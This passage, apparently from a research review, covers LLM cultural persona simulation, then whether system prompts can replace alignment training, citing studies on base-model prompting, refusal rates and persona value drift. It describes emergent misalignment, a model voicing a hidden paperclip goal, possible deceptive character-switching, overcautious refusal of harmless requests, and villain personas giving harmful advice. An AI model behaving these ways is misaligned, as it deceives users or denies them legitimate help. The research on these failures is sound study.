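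Using the local language without naming a country helped little. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2026) similarly found that naming a cultural perspective helped more than switching language, and that doing both was no better than naming the perspective in English. Locally developed models didn't solve the problem either. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, scored −0.022 on forecasts for the three Arab countries, while the four larger models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais is small, so this is weak evidence about the value of local training data.

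### Easy countries and hard questions

The prompts in Wedgwood's study worked best for countries whose values differ greatly from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and worst for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those last three moved away from the real answers, as GPT-4o's had for Finland. Models seem to reproduce large differences between countries but to reproduce small ones poorly.

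Accuracy also varied widely by subject. All four models adjusted their answers well on religion but much less well on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4's Indian personas expressed far more trust than Indian respondents report, while its Chinese personas did not show the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents express. Its Argentinian and Colombian personas were too optimistic about science and technology.

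This is unfortunate for the hospital committee, because whether a patient calls an ambulance probably depends more on trust in hospitals than on belief in God.

### Personas built from survey answers

Abels and colleagues try to replace the model's assumptions about a country with data from it. Their method works in four steps:

1. A program draws real respondents from the target country's World Values Survey data.
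2. It turns each respondent's answers to the ten map questions into short descriptions that begin with "You". A language model writes these descriptions in advance.
3. A model receives one respondent's descriptions and a new survey question, and the program reads off the probability it gives to each option.
4. The program averages those probabilities over all the sampled personas.

They tested twelve models on 35 other survey questions in ten countries, nine of them at the outer edges of the cultural map. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted national averages better than a country label or demographic facts did. Predictions improved most for countries that the models otherwise predicted badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a value persona helped only a little, which suggests that the values already provided most of the useful information.

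A model given a description of someone who opposes homosexuality may portray that person as conservative about everything. Descriptions worded to discourage this generalization produced smaller errors than those that were not.

Some of the test questions are closely related to the map questions. For example, a person's view of homosexuality gives some indication of their view of divorce. The method might do worse on less related questions, such as one about hospital leaflets.

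Even these personas were under-dispersed. The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature T, which flattens the probabilities by replacing each p_k with a value proportional to p_k^(1/T). On an ordered scale, however, this also tends to drag the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(b·r_k).

r_k is the number of option k, and the program chooses b to keep the average the same. A positive b shifts probability towards higher-numbered options, and a negative b towards lower-numbered ones. An invented example with T = 2 shows the effect.

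| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 4% | 16% | 64% | 16% | 2.92 | 0.47 |
| Temperature only | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 2.78 | 0.84 |
| Temperature and b = 0.18 | 8% | 19% | 46% | 27% | 2.92 | 0.78 |

The researchers chose T for each question using the real answers to all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones.

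The correction doesn't change the average, so it can't fix a wrong one. As written, the formula also applies to each persona separately, so it adds variety by making each persona's answers less certain, not by moving the personas further apart. The total spread can therefore be correct even if the model still understates how much one Ghanaian differs from another.

The larger limitation is that the method needs survey data from the population it simulates, both individual answers to build the personas and more answers to set T. This suits a researcher who has an existing survey of Ghana and a new question. But people are most tempted to simulate groups that nobody has surveyed, and the method doesn't help with those. For example, it can't simulate recent migrants who have heart disease unless somebody has already surveyed them.

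A simpler version uses only published national figures. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compares a profile of each country, written from its average survey answers, with a bare "You are a person living in" prompt. It tests three small models on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The fuller profile brought the models closer to all four target countries, especially Vietnam and India. But a single average profile describes everyone in a country as the same person, so it doesn't help the models reproduce the spread of answers within that country.

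### The charge of misportraying and flattening groups

A persona that gets a group's average right may still represent its members unfairly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the best-known case against such personas in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They collected answers from 3,200 people and four models for 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Most of the questions were open-ended, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?"

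Their first criticism is that models misportray groups. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see. A model may therefore learn what outsiders say about a group. To test this, the researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to answers from real members.

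The question about life in America yielded 24 comparisons for each identity, one for each of six similarity measures on each model. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect did not appear for every group, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword one more positively.

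The second charge is that models flatten the differences within a group. On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from real members of the group. The models often described non-binary people as uniformly troubled by others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants described a more complicated situation. One, for instance, used both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues argue that flattening especially harms groups long portrayed as all alike.

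They also object that an identity prompt treats identity as the explanation for a person's views. When prompted to answer as a Black woman, Llama 2 began most of its answers with "Oh, girl", though survey respondents don't need to signal their identity in their answers.

Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually made its answers more like those of real group members, though this worked less well for White names. Raising GPT-4's temperature made it write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, personas with random hobbies and pets generally did better than demographic ones. A committee looking for overlooked concerns could therefore vary its simulated patients by circumstances, such as living alone or working nights, rather than by ethnicity.

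### Replies to the charge

This study tested models from 2023 and covered American identities, not nationalities. Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will share the problem as long as developers train them to predict likely text. Their argument is convincing for misportrayal, because a model can't easily learn who wrote a text that doesn't identify its author.

Next-word training is less convincing as an explanation for flattening. The standard training penalty, −log P(next word), has the same form as the score in the tests on psychology experiments, and it is likewise lowest on average when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. If 30% of people say one thing and 70% another, the best prediction is 30% and 70%, so this training should preserve variety. Post-training is a likelier cause, because base models predict human responses much better and all four models had gone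 through some form of post-training.

Another reply is that every simulation has to simplify, and that generalising about groups makes it manageable. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) considers this view and answers that the lost differences matter when the results inform policy. Both points seem right for different uses. Flattening matters little if a committee wants to know the average Ghanaian's trust in doctors, but it hides the people the committee needs to find if it wants to know who will ignore the leaflet. Wang and colleagues don't reject all uses either, and are more tolerant of personas that supplement human participants, for example in a pilot study.

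Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, present their results as the opposite of flattening. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents and measured how much of the variation in answers each trait explained:

η² = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups).

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the models. On a World Values Survey question about whether government should provide for everyone, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated people differed by 74. Chen and colleagues call the simulated population a caricature in which identity determines opinion.

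However, a model can both caricature groups and flatten the variation within them. Flattening alone can produce a high η². Suppose that the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, so η² is 10%. If a model reproduces the differences between groups exactly but shrinks the variation within them to 1, η² rises to 50%. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, so they probably made both mistakes.

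The extreme cases are hard to explain away, but the typical excess in η² is less certain. The human figures come from the full surveys, while the models' figures come from only about 100 respondents per question. Groups in samples this small differ by chance. With seven political categories and 99 people, the average η² would be about 6/98, or 0.06, even if politics had no effect. The median excess for the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10. The four checks Chen and colleagues describe for their estimates don't address this effect of sample size.

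Framing the task as a forecast does not by itself prevent caricature, since the study's prompts already asked the model to predict how a specific person would answer. Asking for the probability of each option instead of a single answer brought the overall spread of answers much closer to the real one. On a scale where 0 means that two distributions are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap, Claude Sonnet 4.6's distance from the real World Values Survey answers fell from 0.27 to 0.04. But its exaggeration of demographic differences hardly changed, so a simulation can match a whole population well and still misdescribe the groups in it.

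A lookup table of answers from real people with the same traits was also 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the models at predicting individuals' answers on this survey. The larger models did not reliably do better on either problem.

### A country prompt compared with fine-tuning

Developers can also train cultural knowledge into a model's weights. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, did this with a method called CultureSPA, which uses hardly any outside data about the cultures:

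1. Llama-3-8B writes about 13,000 new questions in the style of the World Values Survey.
2. It answers each one without a country and then as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. A program keeps the answers that changed when the prompt named a country.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on those answers, with the country still in the prompt.

The score measures how close the model's answers came to the most common answer in each country, with 100 as a perfect match. The table shows the average over the 18 countries for the version of the method that produced the headline result.

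| Prompt during the test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No country | 62.3 | not reported |
| Country | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Country, with a request to consider how it relates to other cultures | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| The same, with five real survey answers from the country | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The score rose from 62.3 to 68.0, with 3.9 of the 5.7 points coming from the simple country prompt and the other 1.8 from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still needed the prompt to specify which country to represent. Without fine-tuning, a better prompt brought the model to 67.5, so adding a sentence or two of text could achieve most of the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped another model, Mistral-7B, more, raising its score with the simple country prompt from 61.7 to 65.8.

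These small gains make sense because the training data consisted of the model's own role-play. Fine-tuning could make the model use its knowledge of Kenya more consistently, but it couldn't teach the model anything new about Kenyans. Training on real survey answers might do more, but this comparison doesn't test that.

The scoring also doesn't penalize a model for erasing disagreement within a country. A model that gives every Kenyan the most common Kenyan answer would score 100. Since step 3 discards the cases where nationality made no difference, the training may teach the model that nationality nearly always matters. Xu and colleagues found that keeping only the changed answers gave the best scores, particularly for countries the model had represented poorly. They did not measure whether this also made the simulated Kenyans more alike.

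Steering is a middle option between prompting and training. Dang and colleagues shifted their models' internal activity along a direction associated with secular or self-expressive values, without changing the weights. Moving a model along one dimension of the cultural map also moved it along the other. Real societies show a similar correlation, but the link in the models makes it hard to adjust the two dimensions separately for a country that doesn't fit the usual pattern.

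## Whether a prompt can replace alignment training

In the CultureSPA experiment, naming a country in the prompt produced most of the improvement, and fine-tuning added less than two points. If one sentence can achieve most of what training does for a country's values, a one-page prompt might do the same for good values and safe conduct in general. That would save developers a lot of work, since they could write the page in an afternoon and correct it the next day.

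Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot for heart patients it has discharged. It could download an open model with little safety training and start every conversation with a paragraph describing an assistant that is careful and honest, admits what it doesn't know and never helps harm anyone. The hospital would need to know whether this paragraph makes the model as safe as alignment training would.

### How alignment training works

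In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so its answers score well. People can usually tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written a perfect one. But they judge individual answers rather than the assistant's character, and this is a likely source of the sycophancy seen in simulated critics.

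Other methods start from written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests using a list of principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model replaces the human raters and compares pairs of answers against the same principles, and its choices guide the reinforcement learning.

Character training works similarly but aims at a whole personality. According to Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company's researchers write descriptions of the traits they want. The model then invents questions that would bring out each trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the description. Lambert notes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that public research on character training was still scarce in mid-2026.

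The case for using a prompt instead has three premises:

1. The model has already learned what good conduct looks like.
2. A prompt can call up that conduct.
3. The prompt stays in force wherever the model is used.

If all three premises hold, alignment training is unnecessary. The last premise covers cases like long conversations and hostile users, and it could fail even if a prompt worked perfectly on the opening question.

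### What a model learns before alignment training

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the best-developed account of why a language model might already be able to behave well. In this account, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

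On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Training on a request x paired with an answer y makes the Assistant more like a character who would answer x with y. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character would slip a security hole into the code 90% of the time, and an ordinary one 5% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of malice is

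(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15,

and after a second example it is 0.77. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it about equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. Experiments fit this reasoning. When researchers added such a request to the training prompts, the same insecure code no longer made the model broadly malicious.

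Models don't literally carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all fine-tuning as an update of this kind. But the comparison supports the case for prompts, because if training works by providing evidence about a character, a prompt that provides the same evidence might have the same effect.

Research on models' internal activity gives this some support. The directions in this activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy shift when either a prompt or training encourages the trait. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that post-training mostly turns existing traits up or down. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode the emotion in a text as well as instruction-tuned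 models do. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant still took on some of the characters' traits.

The models' behaviour sometimes reveals its sources too. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. A developer is unlikely to have rewarded either answer in training.

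### Gaps in what the model has learned

The paperclip answer also shows why this evidence only partly supports the case for prompts. A model learns bad conduct as well as good during pre-training, and it can imitate either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers inherits the values in those fragments, including some that nobody intended.

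Some of the behavior developers want from an AI is rare in human writing. Few stories feature an AI that is comfortable with being switched off, works alongside thousands of copies of itself and does not mind having no lasting memory. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the assistant behave better, and adding more descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. A prompt can also describe an admirable AI, but the model then has only that description to work from.

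Post-training also adds internal features that the base model lacks, according to studies cited by Marks and colleagues. These made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but they often concerned refusals or responses to false information, which a safety prompt would need to call up.

Nor is it certain that the Assistant accounts for everything a finished model does. Marks and colleagues leave several possibilities open.

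| View | What might drive behaviour besides the Assistant | Would a good Assistant be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing, because the model only runs the simulation | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character appears | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Only if it plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | The plot of the story in which the Assistant appears | No |
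| Shoggoth | The model itself, with alien goals of its own | No |

A router that switches between characters is perhaps easier to imagine than the shoggoth, a fictional monster that online jokes show wearing a friendly mask. Suppose that a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would deceive users even though neither character lies.

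One experiment shows that finished models do more than predict text neutrally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances.

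Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it received the opening of a recipe for anthrax, even though the text contained no user or Assistant. Training had apparently affected the model's output well beyond the Assistant's lines, and it is not obvious that a prompt describing the Assistant would have such a broad effect.

Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle which view is right. Their theory is hard to refute because they explain many of the strangest answers, such as a model denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting itself, as failed attempts to play a consistent character. The alternative views don't clearly favour training over prompting either. A shoggoth could play a trained persona as easily as a prompted one, and if routers form during post-training, that is a reason to do less post-training.

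### Prompting a base model to behave well

Researchers tried using prompts to make models behave well long before the persona selection model was named. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this with Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, in which an AI was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. The team wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, aims that many later projects adopted.

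With the prompt, the models did better on a test of about 200 questions, each of which asked them to choose the better of two prepared replies. They also wrote less toxic text, and when the opening text was toxic, larger models benefited more. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the AI refusing a dangerous request. This is good evidence that a prompt can produce behaviour it doesn't explicitly describe or demonstrate. The larger models lost little ability with the prompt and got better at writing Python code. Small models got worse at it, apparently because the prompt confused them.

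Askell and colleagues nevertheless called the effect modest compared with the overall goal of alignment. Choosing between two prepared replies, as the models did in the tests, is easier than writing a good one. They found it ironic that the models scored best on honesty yet still made things up in conversation. They also worried that a prompted model would imitate someone who seems honest rather than be honest about itself. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight, because a helpful human assistant could.

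Two years later, a much shorter prompt appeared to do much better. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave base models a general description of a good assistant and three example answers, about 670 words in total. One example answer declined to help someone who wanted to torture a friend for stealing money, explained why, and suggested better ways to deal with the theft. The table gives average safety scores out of 5 on 200 harmful requests, as judged by ChatGPT.

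| Base model | No examples | Three examples | Eight examples | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | not reported | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

On requests like these, the prompts nearly matched alignment training, and with Mistral they outperformed it. The trained Llama-2-70B was also overcautious and refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

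Lin and colleagues argue that alignment training is largely superficial. They generated answers with the aligned version of Llama-2-7B, then checked which token the base model ranked most likely at each position, given the same preceding text. The two models had the same top-ranked token 77.7% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and these were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

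But a small share of tokens can make a large difference. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request may depend on one token, such as "Sure" or "Sorry" at the start of the reply, and a base model will tend to continue in line with either opening. Most later tokens in a refusal would then count as unchanged by alignment training, even if the base model would never have refused by itself.

The prompt also borrowed from other developers' alignment training. Lin and colleagues adapted their description of a good assistant from one written for Meta's trained Llama 2 model, and modelled the style of the examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They say that training may still be needed for coding, mathematics and agents that act for a user.

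### Where prompted base models fall short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's first answer and its answer to a follow-up from 1 to 10. Every prompted base model had a lower average score than its alignment-trained version.

| Model | First answer, prompted | First answer, trained | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, trained |
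|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The gap was small for Llama 2, which Lin and colleagues had used, and much larger for the two stronger models. Follow-up answers suffered partly because each of the three examples contained only one question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the trained version still scored 7.73. Adding more examples of good first answers helped only up to about 10 to 30 examples.

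Some of the prompt's apparent success had other causes. With the same settings for choosing tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no prompt and 7.00 with the full prompt. The examples produced this gain, since the written description of a good assistant made no clear difference. This suggests that the hospital's paragraph, which is a description without examples, probably won't work well. A base model may treat it as the opening of a document rather than an instruction.

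For someone with very little data, though, prompting can be the better choice. Zhao and colleagues found that putting 3 to 30 examples in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt produced better first answers than fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to catch up. Fine-tuning produced better answers to follow-ups. The study tested instruction following but not safety, so its results limit the claim that a prompt can replace post-training in general but do not overturn the safety scores.

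### Safety prompts on a model with some training

Few people now start from a base model, because finished assistants are easy to download. A small experiment for CS 2881r, a Harvard course on AI alignment, tested whether a prompt could make up for missing safety training in one such assistant. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model without extensive safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with additional safety training.

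The system prompts came in three styles: a few sentences asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant; a list of eight principles; and thirty lines of rules. The experiment covered every combination of the three, as well as no prompt. Each model received 200 toxic requests that it should refuse and 200 that sounded alarming but were harmless, such as one asking how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter.

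With a suitable prompt, the DeepSeek model refused toxic requests at a rate within 5% of the safety-trained model's. It also refused fewer harmless requests, about half as many on the hardest set and between a fifth and a tenth as many on a broader set. However, the safety-trained model was a weak baseline on this measure because it refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests. A better safety-trained model might have refused the toxic requests while still helping with harmless ones, such as testing a spam filter.

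The comparison has other problems. One model was built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, so some of the difference may come from the base models rather than from prompts or safety training. On a knowledge test, a length limit often cut the DeepSeek model off before it answered, which makes the accuracy comparison nearly useless. The experiment had only three runs, each with a fresh sample of questions, and rates of needless refusal varied widely between runs.

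The same prompts worked less well on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which generally refused more toxic requests but also more harmless ones. On these models, at least, the prompts seem to have increased caution more than judgement. A hospital chatbot that won't discuss an overdose of heart tablets with a frightened patient would be dangerous, even if it scored well on refusing toxic requests.

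### A safety monitor and its costs

Hu and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of personas on six small open models. One of their twelve personas was a "Safety Monitor", a specialist who looks for possible harms, considers the intent behind a request and avoids refusing harmless ones. They tested it on JailbreakBench, a collection of requests designed to get around a model's safety training.

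With the longest version of this persona, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, an increase of 14 refusals on only 79 requests. The sentence "You are a safety monitor" alone produced 7 more refusals. The starting figure matches the model's score with an empty system prompt. With Qwen's usual one-line prompt, the model refused 55.7% of requests, so the gain over normal use was about 15 points.

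The table shows results for five of the models, each with its default settings and with a persona matched to the task. The refusal rate is the average over three sets of harmful requests. MMLU is the exam-style knowledge test on which expert personas had already given disappointing results.

| Model | Refusals, default | Refusals, persona | MMLU, default | MMLU, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
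| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.5% | 87.4% | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 34.4% |

In a separate comparison of persona lengths, the shortest expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. Longer personas therefore improved safety but reduced factual accuracy. This fits Hu and colleagues' view that personas favour following instructions over recalling facts, because models also learn to refuse through instruction tuning.

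The largest drop in the table is Llama's fall to 21.8% on social science questions with the "helpful assistant" persona, which is worse than guessing among four options. With the same persona, it scored 68.0% on a miscellaneous group of subjects, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. The researchers scored each question by the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, and the persona may have distorted those probabilities.

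The safety gains also call for some caution. Every request in the three safety sets was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and Hu and colleagues did not measure needless refusals. The tested model also usually judged whether its own answers were refusals.

The two R1 models in the table were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, meaning they were trained on its outputs. According to Hu and colleagues, that training data covered reasoning, code and science but not safety. These models refused at most 0.5% of the requests in any of the three sets, whatever persona or training method the researchers tried. They may not have learned to refuse in the first place, which would leave no refusal behavior for a persona to strengthen.

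This explanation is plausible, but the test's design may partly account for the result. Reasoning models think at length before they answer, and the test cut off every response after 256 tokens, so some refusals may have come too late to count. A different model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused many more toxic requests in the Harvard experiment once it had a system prompt. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, also warns that distillation may weaken safety. However, the three safest models it compared were all reasoning models, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause.

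### Why prompts depend on training

If the zero refusals hold up, they suggest that prompts depend on the training they are meant to replace. The Safety Monitor worked best on models that had already learned to refuse and to obey a system prompt. Llama, which its developers had tuned most heavily for system prompts, gained the most refusals, and Mistral, which has no default system prompt, gained the fewest. But Mistral already refused 85.5% of the requests, so it had less room to improve.

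Base models respond to personas, and training usually makes them more responsive, though not always or evenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effect of persona details on base models and their trained versions. Depending on the pair of models, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before. In OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks.

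Worked examples in a prompt depend less on alignment training than descriptions of an assistant do. Lin and colleagues used base models with no instruction tuning, and three examples still raised the models' safety scores considerably. A hospital that wanted to avoid post-training would do better to write sample conversations than to describe a virtuous assistant.

Training a model to follow instructions is also different from training it to have good values. A developer could do only the first and leave the values to the system prompt. This is the most reasonable version of the argument that a prompt can replace alignment training, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a method for training reasoning models, supports part of it. OpenAI takes a model trained only to be helpful, shows it written safety policies along with a request, and gets answers that reason through the policies. However,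 a model that behaves well only because its instructions tell it to may behave badly when someone else writes them.

### Using prompts to produce training data

OpenAI trains the model on answers it gave with the policies in its prompt. It first removes the policies from the input, leaving the request, reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to apply the policies by default, without seeing them. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning further.

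Askell and colleagues had introduced a simpler version of this idea, called context distillation. They trained a model to give the same predictions without their long prompt as the original model gave with it. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large general collection, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they are identical. If the prompted model gives a refusal a 90% probability and the unprompted one gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training reduces the divergence by moving the unprompted model's probability from 50% towards 90%.

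Context distillation is different from training on the prompt itself. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it won't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Similarly, training on 14 polite conversations teaches a model to produce text like those conversations, whereas context distillation teaches it to respond as if they were in its prompt.

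The distilled model doesn't have to process a 4,600-word prompt before every conversation. It did about as well as the prompted model on many tests, and people who compared the two preferred the prompted model only about 53% of the time.

Ordinary context distillation copies a prompt's faults along with its benefits, including the loss of accuracy under expert personas. Hu and colleagues try to keep only the benefits with a method called PRISM:

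1. The model writes questions that would suit each of the twelve personas.
2. It answers each question with the matching persona and again without it.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders, and the persona wins only if its answer comes out ahead both times.
4. A small component called a gate learns to recognise the kinds of questions on which personas win.
5. The model learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona. This knowledge goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the gate can switch on or off.

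Comparing the answers in both orders mattered. In an earlier version, the model scored each answer separately, and Mistral rated its mathematician persona higher in 68 of 100 cases. An outside judge found that the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10. Mistral had apparently been giving its longer answers higher scores.

On Qwen, PRISM used the adapter for about three-quarters of the safety requests but only about 6% of the MMLU questions, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The average refusal rate rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, about half the gain from the prompt. On Llama, PRISM did not raise the refusal rate, although the prompt had raised it by 9 points. PRISM protected factual accuracy well but did not reliably keep the prompt's safety gains. It needed only 600 examples and, for Qwen, about 45 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

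The hospital could use the same approach with better judges than the model. It could write its paragraph and a few sample conversations, collect the chatbot's answers to several hundred realistic questions, and have nurses and cardiologists discard any answers that are wrong, needlessly cautious or unsafe. It could then use the remaining answers as training data.

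## How well prompted and trained characters hold up

The hospital's paragraph about a careful, honest assistant could replace alignment training only if the chatbot kept following it after the first question. Patients will argue with the chatbot, talk to it for an hour and ask for things nobody planned for, and the hospital may later connect it to the booking system. A trained character has to meet the same standard, because it can also weaken over time or give in to pressure.

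A character can hold up in some respects and fail in others:

- **Depth** is whether the model keeps the identity when someone questions it, for example by asking whether it is only playing a part.
- **Reach** is whether the model's conduct changes along with its voice. A chatbot can call itself careful and still tell a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday.
- **Durability** is whether the character lasts through pressure, long conversations, new kinds of task and other people's instructions.

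The hospital needs reach and durability much more than depth. It doesn't need a chatbot that insists it is a nurse, and a chatbot that denied being an AI to a patient who sincerely asked would be dishonest. Many experiments nevertheless use famous characters such as Darth Vader, probably because it is easy to tell whether a model still sounds like them.

### Voice without values

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured depth and reach separately in *Personascope*. They had models take on Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader or Marie Curie, using methods such as a two-sentence system prompt, biographical examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 then judged each version on 30 test items.

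Two scores from 0 to 1 summarize the results. Persona-Adoption Depth combines five measures, such as how often the model introduces itself as the character and whether it stays in character when asked to stop. Value Drift combines six, such as how much less often the model refuses harmful requests and how it answers moral questions. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
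|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that takes effect only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions gave similar answers when asked who they were. When they were asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, and the other three gave advice.

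The system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, for both Stalin and Voldemort, although fine-tuning caused more drift on a few value measures. The prompt's wording strongly affected value drift. Four versions that told the model to stay in character scored between 0.56 and 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone scored only 0.18, although it still scored 0.85 for depth.

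Models often took on a persona's voice without its values. Most combinations of model, persona and method scored high on depth and low on value drift, and none scored low on depth and high on value drift. One example is Spiral, a persona with a strange, symbol-laden voice that a short text can bring out in GPT-4o. It scored 0.81 for depth but refused all 40 harmful requests.

This is reassuring about villainous personas, but it raises the worry that a virtuous persona may also mostly change how the model sounds. The value drift score can't test this because it measures only movement towards harm. A model playing Marie Curie scores near zero whether or not the role has made it more truthful.

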